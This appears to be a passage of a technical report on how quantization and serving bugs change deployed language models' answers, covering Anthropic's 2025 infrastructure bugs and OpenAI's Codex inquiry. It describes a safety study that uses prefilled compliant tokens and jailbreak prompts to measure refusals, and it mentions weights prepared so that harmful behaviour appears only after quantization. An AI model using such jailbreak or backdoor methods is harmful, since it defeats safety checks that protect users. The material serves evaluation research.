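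Newer methods cause fewer flips, but the share of answers that flip is still typically larger than the change in score. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collects 1,707 published comparisons between a model and its compressed version on a single task. The typical share of flipped answers was about five times the typical change in score. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but some answers had flipped in 128 of those. For one vendor's releases of Llama 3.1, the median share of flipped answers was 4.8%, while the median change in score was 0.9 points. The collection covers what people chose to publish, including many amateur versions of models from 2023, so it does not show how quantization behaves in general.

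Flips also make it harder to prove that two models are equally good. If a share *d* of the answers flips and the tester wants to show that the scores differ by no more than a margin *m*, the number of questions needed is about

n = 6.18 × d / m²

This gives the test an 80% chance of success if the true difference is zero. Singh applied the formula to two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one made with GPTQ and one with AWQ. On 1,000 arithmetic problems, their scores were 0.58 points apart, but 17.66% of the answers had flipped. Showing that the two versions are equal to within 2 points would take 2,730 problems. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had stated in advance how large a difference would be acceptable.

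The choice of sample text alone can change which method looks better. Kurtić and colleagues found GPTQ better than AWQ on open-ended tasks, while Mekala and colleagues found the reverse on average. When Singh changed only the random selection of sample text, the ranking of the two methods reversed in 5 of 8 comparisons.

Quantization can change the text a model produces even when its benchmark score barely changes. According to *Sable* (2026), Qwen3-32B scored 81.8% in bf16 and 81.9% in FP8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but on Wikipedia text the two versions agreed on the most likely next token in only 94.8% of positions. Chu and colleagues found that batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens. Their tests used other models and texts, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that even mild quantization changes a model's output more than batching does.

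Quantization can also change an agent's behavior in ways that its success rate doesn't show. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested agents that write a program, run it and correct it. None of the 4-bit versions solved significantly fewer problems. But one model, Devstral, tried to use its tool for running code in 42.0% of cases in bf16 and in only 27.0% or 21.4% after quantization, depending on the method.

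Changed answers to individual requests do not by themselves prove that quantization has done harm. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, ran three small models on harmful requests in bf16 and in 8 bits. The 8-bit versions were almost indistinguishable from the originals by a standard statistical measure, and the overall rate of harmful answers did not change significantly. Yet the verdict on whether the answer was harmful changed for 3% to 10% of the requests. When a model's decision is close, any small disturbance can tip the answer either way. The overall rate is better evidence of a change in the model's tendencies, but an evaluator who has seen a model refuse a particular request cannot assume that the quantized version will refuse it too.

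Quantization can also make a model more sensitive to batching. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) found that with LLM.int8(), which rounds activations to 8 bits, answers depended on which other requests shared the batch. This did not happen with NF4, which rounds only the weights.

### Refusals can move in either direction

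Kaya mainly wanted to know whether 4-bit models refuse harmful requests as often as their originals. He tested the same three models in two ways. Each has 3 to 4 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a laptop. In the "forced start", he wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue, which shows how easily the model can be made to comply. In the "free start", he gave the model a jailbreak prompt (a request worded to get around its safety training) and let it begin the answer itself. Another language model judged whether the answers did what the prompt asked.

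These are the changes in the share of compliant answers after 4-bit quantization, in percentage points:

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and −10.3 point changes were statistically significant in the main tests. In the forced start, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful answers rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Kaya also labeled a sample by hand without knowing which version had written each answer, and estimated a much larger increase of 19.4 points, with a margin of error from 6 to 33. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of jailbreak prompts in bf16 and 34.8% in 4 bits. The 4-bit model also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so its lower compliance isn't clearly an improvement in safety.

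Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of this size would have the same effect. When he shuffled the rounding errors among the weights, or replaced them with random errors of the same size, the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the effect. The change in refusal therefore depended on the pattern of the rounding errors. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, had no significant effect on either model. This may explain why earlier audits disagree. In one audit that Kaya cites, some quantized models changed their refusal rate by up to 57 points, but no Q4_K_M version changed it by more than 3.

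The way researchers measure refusals can exaggerate the effect. Many studies look for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that" and count every other answer as compliance, including the confused answers a quantized model may produce. Abbas and colleagues compared this method with the judgment of two people for eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The true increase in harmful compliance at 4 bits was only about half to two-thirds of the increase in answers without a refusal phrase.

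All of this evidence comes from very small models. Dutta and colleagues found that larger models usually have fewer flips, so a large commercial model's refusals may be more stable. That is a guess until someone tests one in the same way. For Kaya's models, neither the number of bits nor a general measure of quality predicted whether refusals would change, so the only way to find out was to test each quantized version against its original.

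### When the quantized model is the one under test

Some developers avoid the problem by making the quantized model the official one. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the native format of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models is MXFP4, a 4-bit format. A host that serves them in MXFP4 is therefore using the format OpenAI released.

Nvidia releases its Nemotron 3.5 Super model in both bf16 and NVFP4. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia used *quantization-aware distillation*, which trains the quantized model to imitate the original, and tested the result on 36 benchmarks. The NVFP4 version kept a median of 99.62% of the bf16 score and served 2.43 times as many tokens. But a median gives little information about the worst cases, which would matter most to a safety evaluator.

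Quantizing a finished model to the same format can reduce accuracy more. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that an NVFP4 version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 85.8% to 82.0% on school arithmetic but only from 57.7% to 56.4% on MMLU, which tests general knowledge. Each test had 200 questions. Testing only general knowledge would have missed most of the loss. Careful rounding can preserve more accuracy than training a model for low precision. In *OSFP4* (2026), a version of Qwen3-8B trained for 4-bit weights and activations kept 97.4% of its original average score, while the rounding method GPTQ kept 98.2% without retraining.

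A developer can also publish many versions at once. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open models that comes with 23 quantized builds, and outsiders can make more with a single command. Each build has its own weights and may refuse different requests, so a safety report needs to specify which build the evaluators ran.

The changes described so far are accidental effects of rounding, but someone can also prepare a model's weights so that harmful behavior appears only after quantization. Evaluating the full-precision checkpoint therefore does not show that the quantized one is safe. If a developer tests the quantized file and publishes its hash, a host can at least confirm that it has loaded the file that passed, but a host that quantizes the checkpoint itself creates a new, untested file.

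## Anthropic's three serving bugs of August and September 2025

A host can load the same model file that evaluators tested and still serve worse answers if the software around the model is faulty. In August and September 2025, three separate bugs caused Anthropic's Claude models to give some users poor answers. Anthropic described the bugs on September 17 in more technical detail than it usually gives about its infrastructure.

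Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the ordinary run of feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. By then all three bugs were active. (Sonnet 4 was Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time. The Opus models are larger and Haiku 3.5 is smaller.)

| Bug | Models | Dates | Where |
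|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; fix deployed from September 4 to 18 | Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI |
| Output corruption | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | August 25–28 (Opus); August 25–September 2 (Sonnet) | Claude API, on TPUs |
| Sampling error | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From August 25 or 26; rolled back September 4 (Haiku) and 12 (Opus) | Claude API, on TPUs |

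### Short requests on long-context servers

On August 12, Anthropic raised Sonnet 4's context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, from 200,000 to 1 million tokens for some customers (Willison 2025, *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context*). Anthropic had set up separate servers for these long requests. A week earlier, on August 5, its routing software had begun sending some short requests there too, about 0.8% of all requests to Sonnet 4.

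The dates on other platforms suggest that the error followed the new feature. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude, misrouting began on the day of the launch. On Google's Vertex AI, it began on August 27, one day after the feature arrived there according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025). The share of requests misrouted was small on both platforms, peaking at 0.18% on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

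On August 29, a routine change to load balancing sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, twenty times the original share.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Even at the original misrouting rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 messages would have had a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong server if each message had been routed independently. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, it would probably answer the follow-ups too. This concentrated the harm on fewer users, who might get poor answers throughout a conversation while a colleague using the same model for the same kind of task noticed nothing.

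Anthropic does not explain why servers built for long requests gave worse answers to short ones. In *Anthropic full postmortem*, Kellogg (2025) presumed that the long-request servers ran a differently trained version of the model. They might equally have run the same weights with different settings for attention or the KV cache.

### Thai characters in English answers

On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API. A performance optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare in context. Some users who asked a question in English saw a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

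Anthropic first told the public about a fault on August 29. Its notice, preserved in IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), dates the problem with Opus 4.1 from 17:30 UTC on August 25 to 02:00 on August 28 and attributes it to an update of the inference stack, the software that runs the model. The dates and models match those of the corruption bug. The notice did not mention Sonnet 4, whose answers the same misconfiguration continued to corrupt until September 2. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, thought the notice notable because complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded.

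### The token that disappeared

The sampling bug's history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic discovered that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Engineers added a workaround.

The cause was a mismatch in precision. Claude computes next-token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format, but the part of a TPU that handles them works natively in fp32, a 32-bit format. To save time, the compiler, which translates the model's code into instructions for the chip, converts some operations to fp32 by default. The extra precision is a problem only when two operations that must give consistent results for the same scores run at different precisions.

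A simplified example shows how rounding can remove the most probable token. Suppose the highest score is 1.00390625. This number fits exactly into fp32, but bf16 cannot hold its last bit and stores it as 1, according to a tutorial for PyTorch, a machine-learning library. One operation finds the maximum in fp32 and gets 1.00390625. Another keeps only tokens whose bf16 score is at least that high. The top token's bf16 score is 1, so it is removed. Anthropic's sampling code has to sort scores spread over tens of chips, but its operations also gave different results for which token was the most probable.

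On August 11, 2025, Anthropic's engineers merged a small program that reproduced the mismatch, and recognized that the compiler was doing what its default setting allowed. They then rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem and removed the December workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. (The postmortem gives both August 25 and August 26 as the deployment date.) The workaround had been hiding a second fault, in an operation called *approximate top-k*.

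Approximate top-k finds the highest-scoring tokens quickly but can miss a few. *Faster Approx. Top-K* (Samaga, Yerram and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version for TPUs, which divides the scores into buckets, keeps the highest score in each bucket and sorts only those. Suppose eight scores fall into four buckets: (9, 8), (3, 2), (7, 6) and (1, 4). The operation keeps 9, 3, 7 and 4, then returns 9, 7 and 4 as the top three. The true top three are 9, 8 and 7, but the operation dropped the 8 because it shared a bucket with the 9.

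More buckets make such collisions rarer. To keep an expected share *r* of the true top *k*, the original method needs roughly

number of buckets = (k − 1) / (1 − r)

The documentation of JAX, the programming library that supplies the operation, gives 0.95 as the default for *r*. With k = 41, that means 800 buckets. If the scores are in random order, the 41st-ranked token has about a 5% chance of sharing a bucket with one of the 40 above it, while the second-ranked token has only about a 1 in 800 chance of sharing one with the first. The errors therefore mostly affect tokens that the server would seldom have picked. The top token cannot be lost, because it always has the highest score in its bucket.

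On Anthropic's TPUs, a compiler bug sometimes made the approximate top-k operation return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The most probable token could then be lost. If that token had a probability of 90%, the server has to choose among candidates that together had 10%, so a token with a 5% chance now has a 50% chance.

The bug was hard to diagnose because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The engineers confirmed it on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on September 4. User reports about Opus 3 then led them to roll back the change on that model too. They also rolled it back on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they never reproduced the bug there.

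Anthropic also replaced approximate top-k with an exact version, which turned out to reduce speed much less than it once had, and standardized more of the calculation on fp32. This repair can also change answers slightly, because tokens near the top-p cutoff may now fall on the other side of it. Anthropic therefore advises that a few users may want to change their top-p value.

### Why the tests missed them

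Before releasing a change to everyone, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations and looks at performance metrics. Its engineers also spot-check the model by hand and release the change to a small "canary" group first. These steps did not stop the three bugs. Anthropic explains that its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a stray token need not spoil the final answer that a benchmark scores.

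A benchmark could have missed the routing error even at its worst. Suppose a misrouted request is 10 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. At the original rate of 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average score falls by 0.08 points, and at 16%, the rate in the worst hour, it falls by 1.6. A benchmark with 1,000 questions and a true score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so even the larger drop could be mistaken for chance variation. Spot checks are even less likely to reveal the error. At the original rate, an engineer who tried 20 prompts had an 85% chance of not seeing a single misrouted one. A canary release also tests a change only under the conditions of that week, and the routing error became serious more than three weeks after it began, when someone changed a different part of the system.

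Better statistics could have helped with the noise. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing two versions of a model question by question instead of by total score. Suppose both versions answer the same 10,000 questions and score around 50%, but the old version gets 550 questions right that the new one gets wrong, and the new version gets 450 right that the old one gets wrong. The score has dropped by one point. A tester who treats the two scores as unrelated samples would calculate that equally good versions would show a drop at least this large about 8% of the time, and would probably dismiss it. But if the versions were equally good, each of the 1,000 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and 550 or more would favor the old version less than once in 1,000 trials.

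Kübler and colleagues tried this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after quantizing its KV cache and attention. The score dropped by 0.79 points, and the chance of such a result from noise alone was about 17 in a million. With enough questions, they could detect drops of 0.3 points. The method can detect a bug only if the test reproduces the conditions in which it appears. No matter how many questions it used, a comparison at the wrong batch size would have missed the sampling bug, and one that bypassed the production router would have missed the routing error.

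User complaints were the best evidence available, but they were confusing because the symptoms and rates differed by platform and many users saw nothing wrong. When negative reports jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine. Its privacy controls also slowed the search. They limit when engineers may read conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not see the exchanges they needed to reproduce a fault.

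Open-source serving software has similar bugs. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2026) collects 90 "silent errors", faults that degrade answers without a crash or a warning, from the public bug reports of vLLM and SGLang. The collection therefore leaves out errors that nobody reported. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 lost almost 30% on a test of everyday reasoning because vLLM misapplied one type of attention, and developers spent months on wrong explanations. Among the 70 resolved cases, the paper attributes 30.6% to the serving framework itself, 25.5% to the way it implemented a particular model, 24.5% to kernels and 19.4% to numerical precision alone.

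Anthropic has since developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and it has added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where they could catch a routing error, and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a critic who thought this missed the point. Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a single function. The published program for the compiler bug only prints its results, so a person has to notice that they are wrong. A test that the top-k operation always returns the highest score would be easy to write. It might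 have passed despite the bug, which depended on the surrounding operations, but it would have been far more sensitive than a benchmark.

### What Anthropic documented and what it only asserts

Anthropic documented the sampling bug best. It published excerpts of the December patch and of the program that reproduced the precision mismatch, along with the message in which it demonstrated the top-k fault to the compiler's engineers. It only described the other two bugs. Outsiders cannot check the 0.8% and 16% figures or the statement that the corruption and sampling bugs did not affect Bedrock and Vertex AI. Anthropic also doesn't say what share of requests those two bugs affected. The postmortem as first published applied the 30% figure to Claude Code users in general, and Anthropic later limited it to those who made requests during the period.

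Anthropic's earlier notices show that such an account can be provisional. The September 9 entry in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) lists two bugs, both as resolved. Three days later, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models. The first entry also describes the routing fix as rolled out, but the fix did not fully reach Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI until later, some time before September 16.

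Anthropic also changed its denial of deliberate cost-cutting. On September 9, it wrote that it never "intentionally" degrades quality because of demand or other factors, but the postmortem leaves out "intentionally." There was some reason for suspicion, since Anthropic's head of reliability, Todd Underwood, acknowledged in a post quoted by InfoQ that the company had had capacity problems through much of July and August. The published evidence is consistent with the denial but could not prove it.

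The denial also doesn't rule out unintended losses of quality from efficiency changes or server load. In its August 29 notice, as copied by IsDown, Anthropic says it often makes changes to improve efficiency and throughput, and intends them to leave quality unchanged. The corruption bug came from one such optimization, and approximate top-k was another. The sampling bug also depended on batch size, which varies with server load, so answers may have been worse at some levels of demand even though nobody at Anthropic chose that.

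Anthropic's postmortem attributes the problems users reported to infrastructure bugs "alone." The bugs clearly caused some of the problems, but to show that they caused all of them, Anthropic would have had to trace each complaint to its cause, and its privacy controls kept engineers from accessing many of the conversations.

### Checking more than the weights

A cryptographic hash of the weights would not have caught the corruption or sampling bugs, because both arose in software that used the weights without altering them. It is less certain that a hash would have missed the routing error. If the long-context servers ran the same checkpoint as the others, their hash would have matched too. If they ran a different one, as Kellogg guesses, both files were still legitimate, and each would have matched its own published hash. To find the routing error, a verifier would have needed to know which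 server answered each request.

Anthropic's promises to customers now reflect this distinction, at least in part. In documentation from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said that models with the same date in their name were identical across all platforms and did not change. On its current page, *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic still promises fixed weights for each model name. But it adds that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and that an update to one of these is the most likely reason if a stable model starts to behave differently. All three bugs were in this part of the system, which can change while the model name stays the same.

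Comparing answers with a reference implementation would have had a better chance. A healthy copy of the model would give a Thai greeting in an English answer a tiny probability, so even one example would stand out. A missing top token is obvious at temperature zero. At higher temperatures a server may properly choose the second-best token, so the verifier needs the random seed or a large number of tokens. (Karvonen and colleagues have tested their method on simulated sampling bugs.)

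Gu and colleagues use a reference to find the faulty component as well. They run the same prompt through both programs and compare the intermediate results with

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

Here X_T is a component's output in the suspect software, X_R is the reference's output at the same low precision, and Y_R is the reference's output at full precision. The bars denote the overall size of a difference, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the only errors come from ordinary rounding, the ratio is near 1 because the suspect software is about as inaccurate as the low-precision reference. The system looks for the first component at which the ratio rises and stays high. It identified the right component on its first attempt in 80% of test cases, at an average cost of about $30, and found four new bugs that the developers confirmed. It examines only model code and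 kernels, so it would not have found Anthropic's routing error. It also needs a prompt that triggers the fault.

The reference also has to be independent of the system it checks. A trusted copy of Haiku 3.5 on the same TPUs, built with the same compiler and run at the same batch size, could have dropped the same tokens and matched the faulty answers. When Anthropic ran its top-k example on CPUs, the results were correct.

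## Complaints of silent degradation and OpenAI's Codex inquiry of October 2025

Anthropic's users were right in August 2025 that some of the answers they were getting had become worse. Many similar complaints are harder to judge. They usually allege *silent degradation*, meaning that a company weakens a model without changing its name or telling anyone. OpenAI's users have alleged this since GPT-4.

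In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* The share of right answers to whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of the model's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), that a change in behavior is not a loss of capability. Every number in the test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version called almost all of them prime and the June version almost none, so both versions were in effect guessing. The June version also tended to put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running unedited. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers and still found that accuracy fell, from 84% to 51%. They attributed the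 fall partly to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when told to, which is also a change in behavior.

A model's behavior, meaning what it does with the prompt it gets, can change even if its capability, meaning what it can do with a good prompt, does not. A customer whose software breaks on a formatting mark still has a real problem, but a new prompt may fix it. Companies also openly change a model's behavior while keeping its name. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an update in August 2026 that would make Sol more reliable with facts and its answers more focused. A user who preferred the longer answers could honestly report that Sol had become worse.

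### How OpenAI investigated Codex

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, a model with tools for editing files and running commands. Complaints about it increased around September 15, 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5-Codex, a new model for it. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user claimed to have written over 300,000 lines of solid code with Codex in August. The user said that by autumn, Codex either hung or stopped before finishing on about two-thirds of tasks.

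The Codex team saw no sign of a decline in its own use of the product or in its main metrics, but it assigned some of its best engineers to the question full time. On October 31, Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, described what they had done and found. (Tibo is Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, and he wrote the account with his team.)

The engineers first improved the feedback command in Codex's command-line program, so that they could trace a bad conversation through all of OpenAI's systems to the hardware that had run it. They were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. OpenAI had just made reporting easier and was encouraging it, so that number is not evidence of a decline. The team wanted enough reports to notice if an unusual share came from one cluster of servers or one type of chip.

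OpenAI also moved all its employees to the setup that outside customers used. At least some had evidently been using a different one, so their good experience was weak evidence about the public service.

The team then removed over 60 *feature flags*, switches that turn a software change on for some requests and off for others, and began to remove 80 more. Most of the flags probably had no effect on the quality of answers, but nobody could have tested every combination, since sixty independent flags allow more than a billion billion.

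To find patterns in real use, the engineers trained statistical models that related hourly user retention to the AI model, the version of the command-line program, the operating system, the time of day, the server cluster, the hardware and the subscription plan. Retention, the share of people who keep using a product, is a crude measure of quality because people also leave over price, usage limits or a better competitor. Older machines may look worse than they are if they serve particular regions or busy hours. The team therefore also ran evaluations on each type of hardware, where it could give every machine the same tasks.

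A separate group spent a working week proposing and testing possible causes one by one. It reviewed over 100 changes to the Responses API, which turns a customer's request into tokens for the model and the model's tokens back into a reply. It also compared the tokens that different versions of the API, going back months, had sent to the model.

### Many small problems

Some of OpenAI's older hardware gave slightly worse results in the evaluations, and the retention analysis gave this finding some support. The team removed that hardware from service but did not name the chips or say how large the difference was, so the cause could have been the chip's arithmetic or the software written for it. Two customers could therefore have disagreed in good faith about the same model. OpenAI routes requests by geography, available capacity and chip type, so one customer could have reached the older machines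 far more often than the other.

The team also found that repeated *compaction* reduced quality. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex has the model summarize it, clears the window and starts again from the summary. After the first compaction, each new summary partly summarizes an earlier one. If each summary kept 90% of the important details, about 73% would remain after three. In evaluations, performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. The team changed the software to avoid summaries of summaries and added a warning about long conversations.

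The clearest fault was in *constrained sampling*, which limits the tokens a server may choose so that the output fits a required format. A bug produced token sequences that were unusual for the model, and the model sometimes changed languages mid-sentence. In the published example, an English explanation of some code switches to Korean and continues with sensible advice about the same code. Tibo and his colleagues estimated that the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

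Two problems came from the model's own behavior. When an edit to a file failed, it sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again, which is dangerous if something interrupts it between the two steps. It also retried slow commands with longer and longer time limits. Users complained that tasks took longer, although the servers' response times had improved overall.

The token comparison turned up two extra newline characters around the section of the prompt that describes the model's tools. The team concluded that they did not affect performance. A verifier that hashed the prompts would still have raised an alarm over them.

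The team also evaluated every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onward, two months of prompt changes, and the effect of turning on web search, and found no regression from any of them. Version 0.45 performed as well as before while using about 10% fewer tokens.

OpenAI reported finding no single large problem that would explain a steady decline. It blamed a combination of smaller faults and changes in behavior over time, some of them encouraged by new features such as compaction. This explanation is plausible, but the published tests could not show whether the served model itself had changed since September. The team compared old and new versions of the client program, the prompts and the encoding of requests, but an old client connected to current servers still gets the current model. OpenAI could have addressed this gap by publishing results from the same evaluation in September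 and at the time of the inquiry. It presumably had such results, since it says that it runs evaluations continuously. OpenAI also did not mention quantization, the cost-saving measure that users most often suspect.

### Complaints and admissions in 2026

Complaints continued with each new model, and several proved correct. Editor J reports in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* that in May 2026 Sottiaux acknowledged that two bugs had degraded GPT-5.5 in Codex over the previous 48 hours, and announced a fix the next day. *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days* describes a translator who noticed that spring that ChatGPT's tone had changed overnight. The translator's exported account data listed GPT-5.5 Thinking as the default model but GPT-5.4 Thinking as the model behind every message.

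*The 272K Reality* (2026) reports that the average time to complete a request to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex rose from about 18 seconds to 59 between July 12 and 19. Users also found that the context window had shrunk without notice from 353,400 to 258,400 tokens, although the published specification was 1.05 million. A smaller window makes Codex compact a conversation more often. Ignoring the space taken up by summaries, a session of a million tokens would fill the larger window twice and the smaller one three times. If compaction still reduced quality as it had in October 2025, this change alone could have made long sessions worse without any change to the weights.

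In August, ChatGPT users had better evidence than their impressions of quality, because their browsers' records of traffic with OpenAI's servers listed both the model requested and the "resolved" model that answered. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a subscriber who had selected GPT-5.6 Pro published a record that showed GPT-5.5-mini as the resolved model. Another user in the thread said the page still displayed GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a third user gave the exact time and identifier of a request that had been rerouted in the same way, without any notice of a usage limit.

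According to a user's post titled *August 26 Update*, OpenAI confirmed part of this, saying that a fault had unintentionally moved about 3% of Pro and Thinking turns to GPT-5.5-mini and that it had fixed the problem. Some accounts were evidently downgraded repeatedly while others had no trouble, since the subscriber who published the first record had not reached the Pro model once since its release.

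But the fault was apparently only one cause. According to the last reply in the first thread, which reads like a statement from OpenAI staff, the company may temporarily limit access to certain models because of an account's activity, even if the customer has paid. The reply gives no details of the checks and adds that such limits will not stop completely. One user stuck with GPT-5.5-mini went four days without an explanation before seeing a banner about suspicious activity. To users, a routing fault and a deliberate security measure looked the same. The record of the resolved model also comes from the server, so someone who controlled the server could falsify it.

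### Telling the explanations apart

Real faults are one explanation for a complaint. The user may also be setting harder tasks, or the novelty may have worn off. People with bad experiences may post more than people with good ones, and the company may be saving money without saying so. More than one of these can be true.

The Codex inquiry found some evidence that users' tasks had become harder. Turns and tokens per session had stayed fairly steady, but users were connecting more outside tools to Codex, and OpenAI's evaluations favored simpler setups. The user who had written 300,000 lines in August may also have been asking Codex to work in a much larger program by October. To test this explanation, a user can restore an old version of the project and repeat an old request several times. If Codex succeeds as often as it used to, the work has probably become harder, but if it fails more often,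 the service or the client program has probably changed. Few users keep the old files, prompts and settings needed for this test.

Fading novelty should depend on how long a person has used the product. Suppose one group started using Codex in July and another in September. If both became dissatisfied in the same week of October, the service probably changed that week. If each became dissatisfied about six weeks after starting, novelty would be the better explanation. OpenAI has the data to make this comparison but has not published one.

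Selective reporting can make a rare fault look universal. A bug that affects 0.25% of sessions would affect 2,500 out of a million, enough to fill a forum thread with true complaints. The number of complaints also grows with the number of users, even if the service stays the same. The forum thread about Codex mixes complaints about the web version, the code editor extension and several models. One participant, who found GPT-5.2-Codex excellent, asked the others which version they were using and how it failed. Without such details, nobody can tell whether two people have the same problem. A random sample of sessions, judged by people who do not know when each session took place, would be much better evidence than a count of posts.

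Undisclosed cost-cutting is the hardest explanation to distinguish from a fault. If quality falls whenever demand is high, the operator may be switching to a cheaper configuration, or its system may have a bug that depends on batch size, like Anthropic's sampling bug. Only internal records showing what configuration each server ran, who approved it and why can settle the question.

That is why users ask companies for a direct answer. A denial has some value, because the company can see records that outsiders cannot and a specific denial that proved false could do it lasting damage. But how much a denial rules out depends on its wording. In a public discussion, a commenter who claimed to work at OpenAI guaranteed that the company does not switch to heavily quantized models under high load. Another commenter asked whether it might switch to lightly quantized ones. The guarantee also does not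 rule out serving a quantized model all the time.

Like Anthropic's denial, such a guarantee does not cover faults that the company has not yet found. Outsiders could check a denial more easily if the company published a dated list of changes to each served configuration, with results from the same test before and after each change. Even then, they would have to trust that the list was complete, unless an auditor could inspect the servers.

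### How many answers it takes to detect a decline

Outsiders can also measure quality themselves, but a small decline takes a surprising number of answers to detect. Suppose a model's true success rate falls from 60% to 57%. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the test's *power*) and accepts a 5% risk of announcing a change when there is none. For independent answers, the number needed in each period is about

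n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, counting changes in either direction, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual results vary. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.57, they add up to 0.485, and the formula gives about 4,200 answers before the suspected change and another 4,200 after it. Because the difference is squared, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many answers.

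Most public tests are far smaller. After the complaints about GPT-5.5 in May 2026, *A brief investigation into the GPT-5.5 regression claims* (bisonbear, 2026) tested the model on 21 programming tasks and compared the results with a run from May 5. The model solved 18 tasks, down from 19. The post calls this a real regression in direction, though not a broad collapse. But an unchanged model with an 88% chance of solving each task would solve fewer tasks on the second run than on the first about 40% of the time. The post appeared on May 18, two days after OpenAI announced its fix, so the second run may also have come too late to catch the bugs.

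Public trackers repeat such a test every day and post the scores. A tracker that runs 50 tasks a day on a model with a true success rate of 60% would need about 85 days of results on each side of a change to detect a three-point fall. A single day's score has a standard error of about 7 points, so scores from 46% to 74% are within normal variation. Even if the normal rate were known exactly, a one-day fault would have to lower the success rate by about 19 points for the tracker to have an 80% chance of catching it. A 48-hour fault, like the one in Codex that May, would have to lower it by about 14 points.

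A tracker that announced a change whenever a day's score fell outside the 95% range would also raise about 18 false alarms a year for each model, about half of them apparent declines. Readers who visit the site because they already suspect a decline are likely to remember the apparent declines. Averaging scores over a week or a month reduces false alarms but delays the discovery of a real fault.

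Trackers that repeat the same tasks can need less data than the formula suggests, because the model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Suppose that out of 50 tasks the model always solves 25, never solves 15 and solves the other 10 half the time. The average is still 60%, but only those 10 tasks add random variation from day to day. The tracker could then detect a three-point fall with about 18 days of results on each side. The conclusion would be narrower, however, because the results cover only those 50 tasks and may show little about other work.

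Users' logs cover a wider range of work. Stella Laurenzo's analysis of Claude Code drew on 6,852 session files, according to TechDefused's *Anthropic pushes back on claims of Claude degradation as user complaints mount*. But the tasks in such logs also change over time, so a difference between two months may not come from the model.

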